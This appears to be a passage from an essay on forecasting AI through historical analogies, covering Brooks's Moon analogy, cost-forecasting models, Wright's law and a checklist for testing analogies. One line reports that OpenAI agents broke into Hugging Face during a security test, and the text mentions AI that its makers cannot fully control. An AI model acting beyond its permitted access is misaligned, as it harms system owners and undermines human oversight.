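Brooks compares AI research from 1956 onward to the balloons, kites and gliders that first put people into the air. In his analogy, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "cracked the power to weight ratio" around 2010 and made powered flight possible. He expects the consequences to be enormous. Airplanes transformed war within four decades, carried mail and bank documents around the world, and eventually brought crowds of tourists to Inca ruins, which the Wrights surely did not foresee.

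But he compares the AI of 2020 to the airplanes of 1910, which only daredevils flew, and expects something else to replace deep learning, as other engines replaced those of 1903. In this analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. No improvement to an airplane will get it there, because that takes a rocket, which works on different principles. He therefore says that a century of improving the basic architecture of current AI won't produce human-level intelligence.

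He adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. A planet's surface gravity grows with its diameter if its density stays the same, and if the Earth were twice as wide, chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. The rocket equation shows how quickly the problem gets worse:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / u)

Here m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel, m₁ is its mass when the fuel is gone, Δv is the speed it has to gain, and u is the speed of its exhaust. A low orbit around the Earth requires a speed of about 7.8 kilometers a second. With exhaust at 4 kilometers a second, and ignoring air resistance and other losses, a rocket has to weigh 7 times as much full as empty. On a planet of twice the diameter, the orbital speed doubles and the ratio rises to 49. At four times the diameter, Brooks's other example, it is about 2,400. Two hundred years ago nobody could have said which of these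 ratios applied to Earth, and Brooks thinks we know as little about intelligence today.

Brooks admits that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works". The beliefs may still be right, but the analogy adds no evidence for them, because he could have kept looking until one fit. Kokotajlo also began with a hunch, but he then checked it against data he had not seen.

A reader who commented on the essay accepted much of the analogy but objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas there should be many useful systems with fragments of a mind between current AI and human-level AI, each of which teaches researchers something. Without such stages, the reader warned, intelligence starts to look like a magic force that a machine has either completely or not at all. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry, where people thought that only a vital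 force could produce the substances of living things until chemists gradually learned to make them. The reader also worried that useful stages might encourage people to keep building longer ladders when they need a rocket.

Airplanes can't reach the Moon because their wings and engines need air. The altitude record for an air-breathing airplane, set in 1977, is less than 38 kilometers, about a ten-thousandth of the distance. Brooks doesn't say what in deep learning corresponds to air, as he would have to for his forecast to follow from the analogy. A natural candidate is human knowledge, since language models learn from text that people wrote and might be unable to surpass what people know.

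### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has already gone beyond human knowledge in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Other AI systems have settled famous open problems in optimization and theoretical computer science. These results are the clearest evidence that human knowledge is not a general limit on deep learning. But the models had practiced on problems whose answers a program can check, so the result may not carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check.

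AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have become good at parts of research. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from them. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

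These results count in favor of Kokotajlo's third step. AI still learns from far more data than people do. Developers train leading models on more than ten trillion word fragments, whereas a person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood. In 2021 this gap seemed a plausible reason why AI would not write theory papers, but AI now produces the proofs in some of them. It has not run a large corporation or led an army, so the data-efficiency argument could still hold for work in which experience is scarce and mistakes do serious harm.

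The forecast in the sixth step is harder to score because Kokotajlo deliberately did not define "size" or "training time". One way to measure them together is to count operations. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years. Outside estimates suggest that developers first used more than this to train a model in 2022, and that OpenAI used about 20 times as much for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If the forecast's "few years" are counted from 2022, they end about now.

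Another way is to count adjustable connections. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest network was a thousandth the size of the brain. That network had roughly 175 billion connections, which implies about 175 trillion for the brain. The largest models whose sizes are public have on the order of a trillion, so by this count the milestone is still some way off.

Estimates of the brain's speed vary by a factor of about a hundred in each direction. At the recent growth rate of training compute, about fourfold a year, that moves the first date by only about three years either way. The choice of a human lifetime as the milestone is a greater source of uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose work Kokotajlo drew on, estimated that repeating the whole of evolution on computers would take about 10^41 operations, a hundred million billion times as many as a human lifetime. AI in 2026 makes that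 milestone look much too pessimistic.

AI has not yet transformed the economy. Output per hour in American businesses grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg, so he evidently doesn't think it exists yet. The forecast of a few years has neither come true nor clearly failed.

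Brooks was right that deep learning would have a huge effect, since more than a billion people now use AI. He also expected people to stay in the loop "at one level or another" for many decades. Six years is too short to test this prediction, and the phrase is so vague that the prediction would be hard to prove wrong. MIT Sloan reports that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, which is some evidence for his view. But agents now work for hours with nobody checking each step. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test.

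That incident suggests that poor control may delay AI much less than it delayed flight. Langley's 1903 aircraft could not stay in the air without adequate control, but an AI system that its makers can't fully control may still do useful work, and companies can sell it.

Brooks's strongest claim is that a hundred years of work on the current architecture won't reach human-level intelligence, and 94 of those years remain. The leading models are still deep neural networks, so no replacement has arrived. The reader's comment on his essay has matched events better so far. Over the past six years, AI has advanced through a long series of useful stages without switching to a new principle.

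### The same history with different mappings

Kokotajlo and Brooks could agree on every fact about aviation and still disagree about AI. Both use an engine's power-to-weight ratio in their analogies. Brooks says deep learning gave AI a powerful enough engine around 2010, so AI is already flying. Kokotajlo, writing a few months later, thought the engine was still too weak and AI had yet to take off.

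The blog post *Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?* (2025) offers a third mapping, suggesting that large language models (LLMs) may resemble Langley's steam-powered model aircraft, which were impressive but a dead end because later airplanes used gasoline engines. It also considers whether LLMs are more like the Wrights' airplane in the hands of a company trying to run an airline with it, but leans toward the Langley comparison.

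| | Kokotajlo | Brooks | *Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning or language models | A flying machine with too weak an engine | An airplane of about 1910 | A steam plane of 1896 |
| The goal | First powered flight | The Moon | A practical airplane |
| What is missing | More of the key variable | A different principle | A different engine |

Some people use the difference between birds and planes without making a forecast. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) asks whether AI should think like people, given that airplanes don't flap their wings.

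Comparing human-level AI to the Moon landing still gives an earlier date than Brooks favors. Apollo 11 landed in 1969, 66 years after the Wrights' first flight. If AI progresses at the same pace from 2012, when deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition, human-level AI arrives in 2078. At triple the pace, it arrives in 2034. Brooks was uneasy even with predictions of seven decades, counting from 2020. To justify a longer wait, he would have to compare human-level AI to escaping a deeper gravity well than the Earth's, and the history of aviation offers no way to estimate how deep.

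Engineers started on rockets while airplanes were still being developed. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his work on the rocket equation in 1903, the year of the Wrights' first flight, and Robert Goddard launched a liquid-fueled rocket in 1926. If AI needs a different principle, someone may already be working on it.

We could learn which mapping is right from evidence about AI, but not from better data on old engines. If models of the current kind keep improving at work where no program can check the answer, such as running a business or learning a new job from a few weeks' experience, comparing human-level intelligence to the Moon will look like a mistake. If they stall at such work while they go on solving mathematical problems, Brooks will have a much better case, and researchers will have a clue about what deep learning needs as an airplane needs air.

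## Forecasts from many technologies instead of one

Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence about AI because it is only one case. Using many cases seems better, and J. Doyne Farmer of the University of Oxford and several colleagues have tested the idea on the recorded costs of dozens of technologies.

An analogy can mislead a forecaster even when the two technologies are closely alike. Nuclear and solar power both make electricity, and both began in the late 1950s, with the first commercial nuclear plant in 1956 and the solar-powered satellite Vanguard I in 1958. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive. A forecaster who used nuclear power as the analogy for solar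 power would have predicted that its price would rise.

Even among technologies that get cheaper, the rate varies widely. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year and the cost of aluminum by about 2 percent. After 20 years at those rates, a transistor would cost 1/22,000 of its original price, and aluminum would cost two-thirds. A 20-year forecast for one based on the other's rate would be wrong by a factor of about 15,000.

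### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond take the forecast from the technology's own past, and use the other technologies to check how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treat cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost. The drift, μ, is the average change in y per year, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The last term, n, is a random shock that differs from year to year and has a typical size K.

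Forecasters usually apply Moore's law by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. If a shortage pushes the price 20 percent above the line, they expect it to return to the line. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the higher price. Shocks also accumulate, so forecasts become less accurate further into the future, even if the forecaster knows the average rate of change exactly.

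To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ times the estimated drift to the latest value of y. They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in y, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between don't affect it.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with hindcasts, which forecast past costs using only earlier data. For each of 53 technologies, they used six consecutive years of data, which give five yearly changes, to forecast every later year in the data up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the six-year window forward by a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. Many of these overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than 6,391 separate cases would be. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by running the same test on thousands of simulated datasets of the same size.

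### How the errors grow

In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error of the forecast is

E² = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the historical record.

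The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this version predicts. The main reason seems to be that shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for this persistence, which changes the formula to

E² = K² / (1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0.63, the errors matched the model closely at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years. This value was chosen to fit the errors, but there was no guarantee that a single value would fit so many horizons at once.

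Suppose a product costs $1.00 today and has the drift and shocks measured for solar modules, μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15, and the forecaster has data on only five yearly changes. The sum τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/5 = 10 at five years and 20 + 400/5 = 100 at 20 years. The simple formula therefore gives typical errors of 0.15 · √10 = 0.47 and 0.15 · √100 = 1.5 in the logarithm of the cost, or factors of 1.6 and 4.5 in the cost itself. With persistence, the factors rise to 1.8 and 7.1. The table uses these larger errors and also shows forecasts for the same product from a record of 33 changes.

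| Yearly changes in the record | Years ahead | Forecast cost | Range with a two-thirds chance | Chance that cost has not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $0.61 | $0.33 to $1.11 | 20% |
| 5 | 20 | $0.14 | $0.02 to $0.96 | 15% |
| 33 | 5 | $0.61 | $0.38 to $0.97 | 14% |
| 33 | 20 | $0.14 | $0.04 to $0.43 | 4% |

With the short record, the forecaster can say little about the cost in 20 years except that it will probably be lower. Most of the uncertainty is about the drift, which contributes 80 of the 100 in the simple formula. A longer record reduces that part, and the errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts shrank as they lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16. The example slightly understates the uncertainty with the short record, because it assumes that the forecaster knows K, which someone with five data points would also have to estimate.

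Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices, using 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when modules cost 82 cents per watt. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10 percent a year and saw about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their trend gives 27 cents for 2024. Modules actually sold for around 10 cents that year, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars, so the central forecast was more than three times too high. The actual price was within the 95 percent range, which ran from about 6 cents to $1.28.

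The other 52 technologies gave Farmer and Lafond a reason to trust the range around the 27 cents, but did not affect the figure itself. Pooling histories in this way therefore helps a forecaster judge how far to trust an extrapolation rather than find a better analogy.

Technologies that improve faster are harder to forecast. Across the sample, the size of the shocks rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 57 percent a year, and had the largest shocks, with K = 0.83. A five-year forecast of that cost based on five yearly changes would typically be off by a factor of 29. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling even faster, 5- to 10-fold a year. If the pattern extends to AI, forecasts that extrapolate a few years of AI prices to 2031 would typically be off by at least as much.

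### Wright's law against Moore's law

Moore's law, in its general form, relates a technology's cost to time, while Wright's law relates it to the total number of units produced. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these two and four other formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

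Nagy and colleagues measured 37,745 forecast errors. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the errors show that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 after five years and 2.6 to 3.7 after 20 years, depending on the formula. These errors are smaller than those in the solar example because most of the technologies were less volatile and because each forecast used all the earlier data. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a forecaster gains much more from knowing how volatile a technology is than from choosing the right formula.

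Two of the other formulas did worse. One ties cost to the current year's output, which assumes that all savings come from economies of scale. It made poorer short-term forecasts than Wright's law, which suggests that past production helps predict cost. Another combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but with 10 or 20 data points an extra parameter mostly fits the noise, and its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

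Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison of Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, using the random-walk method and the same six-year windows as Farmer and Lafond. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Its forecasts also used the true figures for future production. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and errors in that prediction could easily erase the small advantage.

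*From Sputnik to Starship*, published in July 2026, uses Wright's law to predict that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 at the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. These predictions depend on the central scenario's assumption that the payload sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year, its average since 2010. If demand for launches grows more slowly, the cost will reach $300 later, even if Wright's law holds exactly.

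### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

The laws make the same forecast whenever production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that cost c falls at a rate a and cumulative production X grows at a rate r:

c = c₀ · e^(−at) and X = X₀ · e^(rt)

The second equation gives t = ln(X/X₀) / r. Putting this into the first gives

c = c₀ · (X/X₀)^(−a/r)

This is Wright's law with the exponent a/r, although nothing in the derivation says that production causes the cost to fall.

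Solar modules fit this almost perfectly. In Lafond and colleagues' data, a is 0.121 and r is 0.318, which gives an exponent of 0.381. The exponent they measured directly is 0.380. Under Moore's law, modules get 11 percent cheaper every year, while under Wright's law they get 23 percent cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production. The two forecasts agree because production doubles every 2.2 years. If government subsidies made it double every 1.1 years instead, the forecast cost after ten years would still be 30 percent of its original level under Moore's law, but 9 percent under Wright's law.

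Such changes in pace are rare in the data, partly because cumulative production is so smooth. It is the total of everything factories have ever made, so one bad year barely changes it. Lafond and colleagues calculated that if production grows by about 10 percent a year, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth of production itself. On a graph, cumulative production therefore looks almost the same as the passing of time.

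To separate the effects of experience and the passage of time, researchers need a case in which production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War, when the army's needs determined how much factories built. They collected 152 monthly records of labor productivity and cost data on more than 500 products. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labor per car kept falling. Across all the data, experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. Results differed a lot between products. Mishina's earlier study of the B-17 found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped rising when production slowed.

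If the even split holds outside wartime, each law explains half of the fall in costs. Spending more on a technology would then lower its cost faster, but by less than Wright's law predicts. The family airplane would have been another useful test, since its production collapsed after 1946. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases like that to distinguish the two laws, because production of the technologies in their database rarely fell by much.

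### Structured analogies

Forecasters without cost data can still pool cases by asking people what they remember. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. That member said about 40 percent of those teams had given up and the others had taken at least seven years, close to the eight years Kahneman's team eventually took.

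People who rely on one analogy miss information that other cases would provide. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it used the port of Milford Haven in Wales as its analogy, though that port had not operated long enough to show whether it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Green and Armstrong's procedure is meant to prevent this. They recruited experts by email and sent them descriptions of real conflicts, disguised where necessary, with three to six possible outcomes for each. One group chose the outcome they expected. The other group listed analogies, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10 and matched it to one of the outcomes. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of each expert's highest-rated analogy as the forecast. If there was a tie, they took the outcome with the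 most support from the expert's other answers. They used a fixed rule because they thought experts knew useful things but were bad at combining them.

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' protest | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes' pay demand | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Personal grievance at work | 25 | 31 | 36 |
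| Investment in new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Supermarket distribution deal | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Water dispute between countries | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but the athletes' pay demand and the water dispute account for about three-quarters of the total improvement. Each percentage comes from only 8 to 20 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the groups at random, and if people were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any, they counted them as unaided. They say these people did slightly better than the rest of the unaided group, so this choice probably did not exaggerate the benefit.

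The experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time, but their knowledge may explain this as much as the procedure does. Working with colleagues did not help.

In these tests, forecasters picked the outcome of a conflict from a short list, which is unlike forecasting the cost of a technology in 20 years. A later experiment came somewhat closer. Its 55 experts forecast how many people would take part in two government schemes, one that subsidized laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) found that structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 5.1 percent over unaided judgment, though a 2014 manuscript of the study put the gain at 8.4 percent. The experts recalled only about one analogy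 each and made the final forecasts themselves instead of using a rule.

Five of the experts met for dinner, discussed their analogies for two hours and agreed on joint forecasts. According to the manuscript, this improved accuracy by 54.4 percent. The figure comes from one group on one evening and could easily be luck, but it contradicts Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration doesn't help. Neither experiment is strong evidence that structured analogies would improve a long-range forecast of AI. Listing several analogies is worthwhile mainly because it takes little effort and makes it harder to stop at a convenient one.

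### Which technologies enter the datasets

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil, gasoline, corn and cane sugar. That was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but they used the whole record to decide. A forecaster with six years of data would not have known which ones to leave out. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies that went on to succeed, and a forecaster who can't tell whether a new technology will be one of them faces a larger risk.

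The remaining technologies are an odd sample. About three-quarters are chemicals, plastics and metals, many of them from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The rest include transistors, hard disks, solar modules, beer and milk, but no airplanes or software. Nagy and colleagues used every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excluded products that failed after three years, as many aircraft of the 1920s did.

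Lafond and colleagues (2017) warned of a strong sample bias, because researchers had mostly collected the data to draw experience curves and may have preferred products that fitted them. Farmer and Lafond found that their results barely changed when they removed half the technologies at random. This shows that the results do not depend on a few technologies, but it cannot correct for technologies missing from the database. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that forecasters have not agreed on a best method.

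### Cost, capability and research by AI

All these hindcasts measure the cost of a unit that stays roughly the same, such as a kilogram of plastic or a watt of solar capacity, though even these units can change, as televisions did when they got better as well as cheaper. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the price of a fixed level of performance on a test. Even with an accurate forecast of that price, we might not know when AI will be able to run a company, because making today's models cheaper need not lead to new abilities. Price forecasts are even less useful for predicting social effects. An accurate forecast of airplane prices would not have been enough for Ogburn to predict the birth rate.

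AI also does part of the work of improving AI. Computers have long helped engineers design better chips, but no technology in these datasets proposed experiments and interpreted the results, as Claude did in the *TasteVal* tests. Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes a constant drift, but the drift will increase if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose a technology's cost falls by 10 percent a year at first and this rate doubles every ten years. After 20 years, the cost is about a tenth of what a constant rate would give, which is just outside the 95 percent range that a forecaster would calculate from 33 years of data similar to solar's.

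Something similar may already have happened on a smaller scale, since Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long periods. But the drift could stay the same or shrink if each improvement takes more research than the last and AI's help at most offsets the extra work.

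## How the analogies fail and how to check one

Farmer and Lafond's method needs years of cost data, which nobody has for most questions about AI, so forecasters will keep relying on single analogies. The table compares the main ones.

| Source | Target | Metric | Prediction | Outcome so far | Step that held or broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Private airplane | Planes owned | Parlin: a million by 1945 | About 25,000 civil aircraft during the war | Demand broke: planes could not do a car's everyday jobs |
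| Aviation in the 1920s | AI since 2022 | Share prices and use | Investors lose heavily, but use keeps growing | No crash by December 2026 | Conditions for a bubble held; the source gives no date |
| Airliner speed | Computing and the internet | Speed, then general appearance | Cegłowski: the internet of 2060 looks much like that of 2014 | Clock speeds nearly flat, AI training compute growing about fourfold a year | Diminishing returns held; "good enough" broke for AI |
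| Electric power | Computing | Who supplies computing | Greenberger and others: large central utilities | Wrong in the 1980s, partly right since 2006 | Economies of scale broke, then returned in another form |
| Mainframe and PC | AI services | Where AI runs | Ahn: everyday AI moves to personal devices | Most use is still in data centers | Performance is holding; price is not yet |
| Bird muscle and engines | Transformative AI | Computing power | Kokotajlo: within a few years of brain-scale training | Undecided | The key variable mattered, but flight also needed control |
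| Airplane and Moon rocket | Human-level AI | Range of abilities | Brooks: a century of improving current methods won't be enough | Undecided, with 94 years left | Nothing in AI clearly corresponds to the air that airplanes need |

Only the forecasts about private planes and computer utilities are old enough to score fully, and neither had come true by its deadline. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show what went wrong, and the newer forecasts share several of the same weaknesses.

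### Choosing the source, the metric and the dates

Some forecasters pick an older technology because its history ended the way they already expect AI's to end. Brooks admitted doing this with the Moon. A useful test is whether the forecaster would have changed their mind about AI if that technology's history had turned out differently.

Asking experts doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the arguments that Kurzweil and others had drawn from the history of technology, and relied on surveys of AI researchers instead. In the more recent survey, only 31 percent of the people asked replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters organized. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of the researchers surveyed had absorbed the same view of history as Kurzweil. A survey that agrees with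 an analogy only weakly confirms it if the respondents had the analogy in mind when they answered.

If a forecast doesn't specify a metric, people can choose one after seeing the outcome. Cegłowski's forecast about computing allows this. In Idle Words, he pointed out that people were moving from desktops to laptops and phones with weaker processors, and concluded that computers were getting slower. Anyone who counted users would have called the same years a boom. Both descriptions were accurate, so a forecast that computing will "level off" can come true or fail depending on the metric.

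A forecaster who can freely choose the date and pace can produce an even wider range of forecasts. Three versions of the mainframe analogy put AI's equivalent of the Apple II in 2021, 2029 and 2037. *Forecasting: Its Role and Value for Planning and Strategy* (1995), by Spyros Makridakis of the business school INSEAD, shows that ordinary trend lines have the same problem, using copper prices as an example. Over 28 months, the inflation-adjusted price fell by about half, and a smooth declining curve accounted for 97 percent of the variation. But the price was flat over the surrounding 14 years, rose between 1932 and 1974, and fell between 1800 and 1994. The curve fitted best over the shortest period, which was the least useful for a long forecast.

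Makridakis trusted the forecast from the longest period, which was that copper would cost $2.40 a kilogram in 2005, in 1994 dollars. That was fairly close, but by 2024 the price was about $4.30 in the same dollars, so even 194 years of data were not enough to predict whether it would rise or fall.

### Demand, survivors and known differences

Mistaking improvement for demand means assuming that people will buy whatever engineers learn to make better or cheaper. The family airplane is the clearest case, and supersonic travel is another. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) argued that the height of buildings had hardly tracked the underlying technology. The Great Pyramid remained the world's tallest building for about 3,800 years. Builders learned a great deal in that time and could probably have built higher long before anyone wanted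 to pay for it.

Strong demand doesn't guarantee quick development either. The same commenter mentioned penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928. Doctors hardly used it for more than a decade, though millions of people needed it.

Forecasters also tend to remember only technologies that succeeded. Those who predicted a plane in every garage remembered that the car had started as a rich man's toy and become cheap, but they gave less thought to steam yachts, which had started the same way and stayed expensive. The datasets of falling costs similarly leave out products that failed early.

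Korzekwa's patterns may also reflect survivorship bias. He writes that the first version of a new technology is almost always of very low practical value and then improves very quickly, but he says he has not rigorously checked how widely this holds. Many failed technologies also had a first version of little value but never improved quickly. The pattern may therefore describe successful inventions well but not help anyone recognize one at the start.

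In the last common failure, forecasters notice the difference that later ruins their forecast but find a reason to discount it. Greenberger saw that computing had no real equivalent of electrical appliances. But he added that inventors had developed most appliances well after the equipment for distributing electricity, which implied that computing's appliances would also come later. He was using the analogy to explain away evidence against it. Computing's appliance turned out to be the personal computer, which didn't need the utility.

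The promoters of private planes did something similar with the shortage of airfields.

### What trend lines miss

Despite these failures, an analogy can suggest a cause of change that has not yet affected the data. In 1984 IBM's chairman, John Opel, predicted that its sales would double from $50 billion to $100 billion by 1990. Makridakis calculated that extending the past trend gave $110 billion, so Opel's forecast looked cautious. IBM hired more than 100,000 people to prepare for the growth. Ten years later its sales were $64 billion, and it had lost more than $13 billion in four years.

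A comparison with other giant companies would have raised doubts that IBM could keep growing at its usual rate, which required about $8 billion of new sales every year, more than the total revenue of all but a few dozen American companies. A comparison with the minicomputer, which had already taken customers from the mainframe, would have suggested that the personal computer was a threat. Neither comparison would have produced the $64 billion figure, but either could have persuaded IBM to hire more slowly.

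Greenberger's best passages also describe mechanisms. He imagined computing as a service available everywhere, like electricity, and asked what an insurance company would do with it. He expected an insurer to price each customer individually instead of selling a few fixed plans. The less risky half of the customers would get better rates and leave competitors that still sold fixed plans, so the insurer could cut its rates further and attract still more of them. Car insurers that monitor how their customers drive now compete in much this way, which no one could have predicted from a graph of computer speeds or sales.

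Hatz (2025) makes the same defence in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear technology. Critics often object that AI is software with thousands of uses, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object with one. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful because of such differences. For instance, inspectors can track uranium much more easily than code, which has led several researchers to propose controlling the chips that AI needs. The comparison has also supplied concepts, such as deterrence, and made ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

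This defence has limits. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so the sample over-represents people who had found the analogy useful. The defence also works better for policy ideas than for forecasts. A policy idea that comes from a poor analogy may still be good, and people can judge it separately, but a date that comes from one has nothing else to support it.

### Single cases and views of history

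Hatz also describes the problem of relying on a single case. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Researchers have blamed the growing tensions of the Cold War, reluctance to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy, American domestic politics, and Soviet suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance. Because all of these were present at once in a single case, nobody can test whether the plan would still have failed without one of them. A forecaster who says that a similar plan for AI would fail "for the same reason" therefore has to guess the reason.

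Aviation and computing have the same limitation. Researchers cannot observe how the 1930s would have gone without the stock market boom that came before, although they can sometimes find a partial substitute, such as the months in 1934 when the airlines lost their mail contracts.

The relevant part of the historical case can also change as AI develops. Hatz found that early studies often compared AI with the first years of nuclear research, while more recent ones often use the later period of treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that the best analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

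Fisher and Severini make the broader criticism that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about how history works, and much less about the technology. Both sides need answers to three questions about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down. They explain the last question as a race between new ideas and bottlenecks. Progress accelerates if each advance makes the next one easier, and stagnates if problems become harder faster than people find solutions.

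Historical evidence supports both outcomes. Computer hardware improved exponentially for decades. But one study estimates that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so research effort would have to double in that time to keep progress steady. In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

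They are right that a forecaster's view of history affects which analogy seems natural, but they go too far in suggesting that science can't prove or disprove answers to the three questions. Even if broad beliefs about progress may survive any evidence, evidence can disprove the forecasts that follow from them. Adams's view of history led him to predict a date, which has passed, and Parlin's led him to predict how many airplanes there would be, which the government could count.

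Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in a forecast can help it come true. If enough companies and governments believe that powerful AI is inevitable, they will race to build it first. But belief is not always enough, as American manufacturers believed in the personal airplane in 1946 and the market still collapsed.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that historical analogies have limited value because human-level AI would be unprecedented. They still want historians of technology to join the forecasters, to find blind spots and challenge shared assumptions.

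### A checklist

Before relying on an analogy, a reader can try to write down six things:

1. The mapping: which features and dates correspond, and how fast the target moves compared with the source.
2. The metric: one quantity, with a deadline.
3. The mechanism: what caused the change in the source, and what evidence there is that the same cause operates in the target.
4. The strongest disanalogy: the difference most likely to ruin the forecast, and how much it would change the result.
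5. A rival source: another technology that resembles the target about as well but had a different history.
6. A failing observation: something that would make the forecaster give up the forecast, and the date by which it would have to appear.

The mechanism deserves the most scrutiny because evidence about it can sometimes replace the analogy. In 1939, a forecaster who studied the history of explosives would have expected only slightly better explosives. A physicist could have compared the mass of a uranium nucleus with the masses of the pieces it splits into, and calculated that a kilogram of uranium could release about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. That calculation showed how much a bomb would matter, though not whether anyone could build one.

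Sarma and colleagues give good examples of observations that would count against a forecast. They say that people who expect human-level AI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. People who expect it soon also need to name observations that would count against their forecasts.

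### Makridakis's forecast from the industrial revolution

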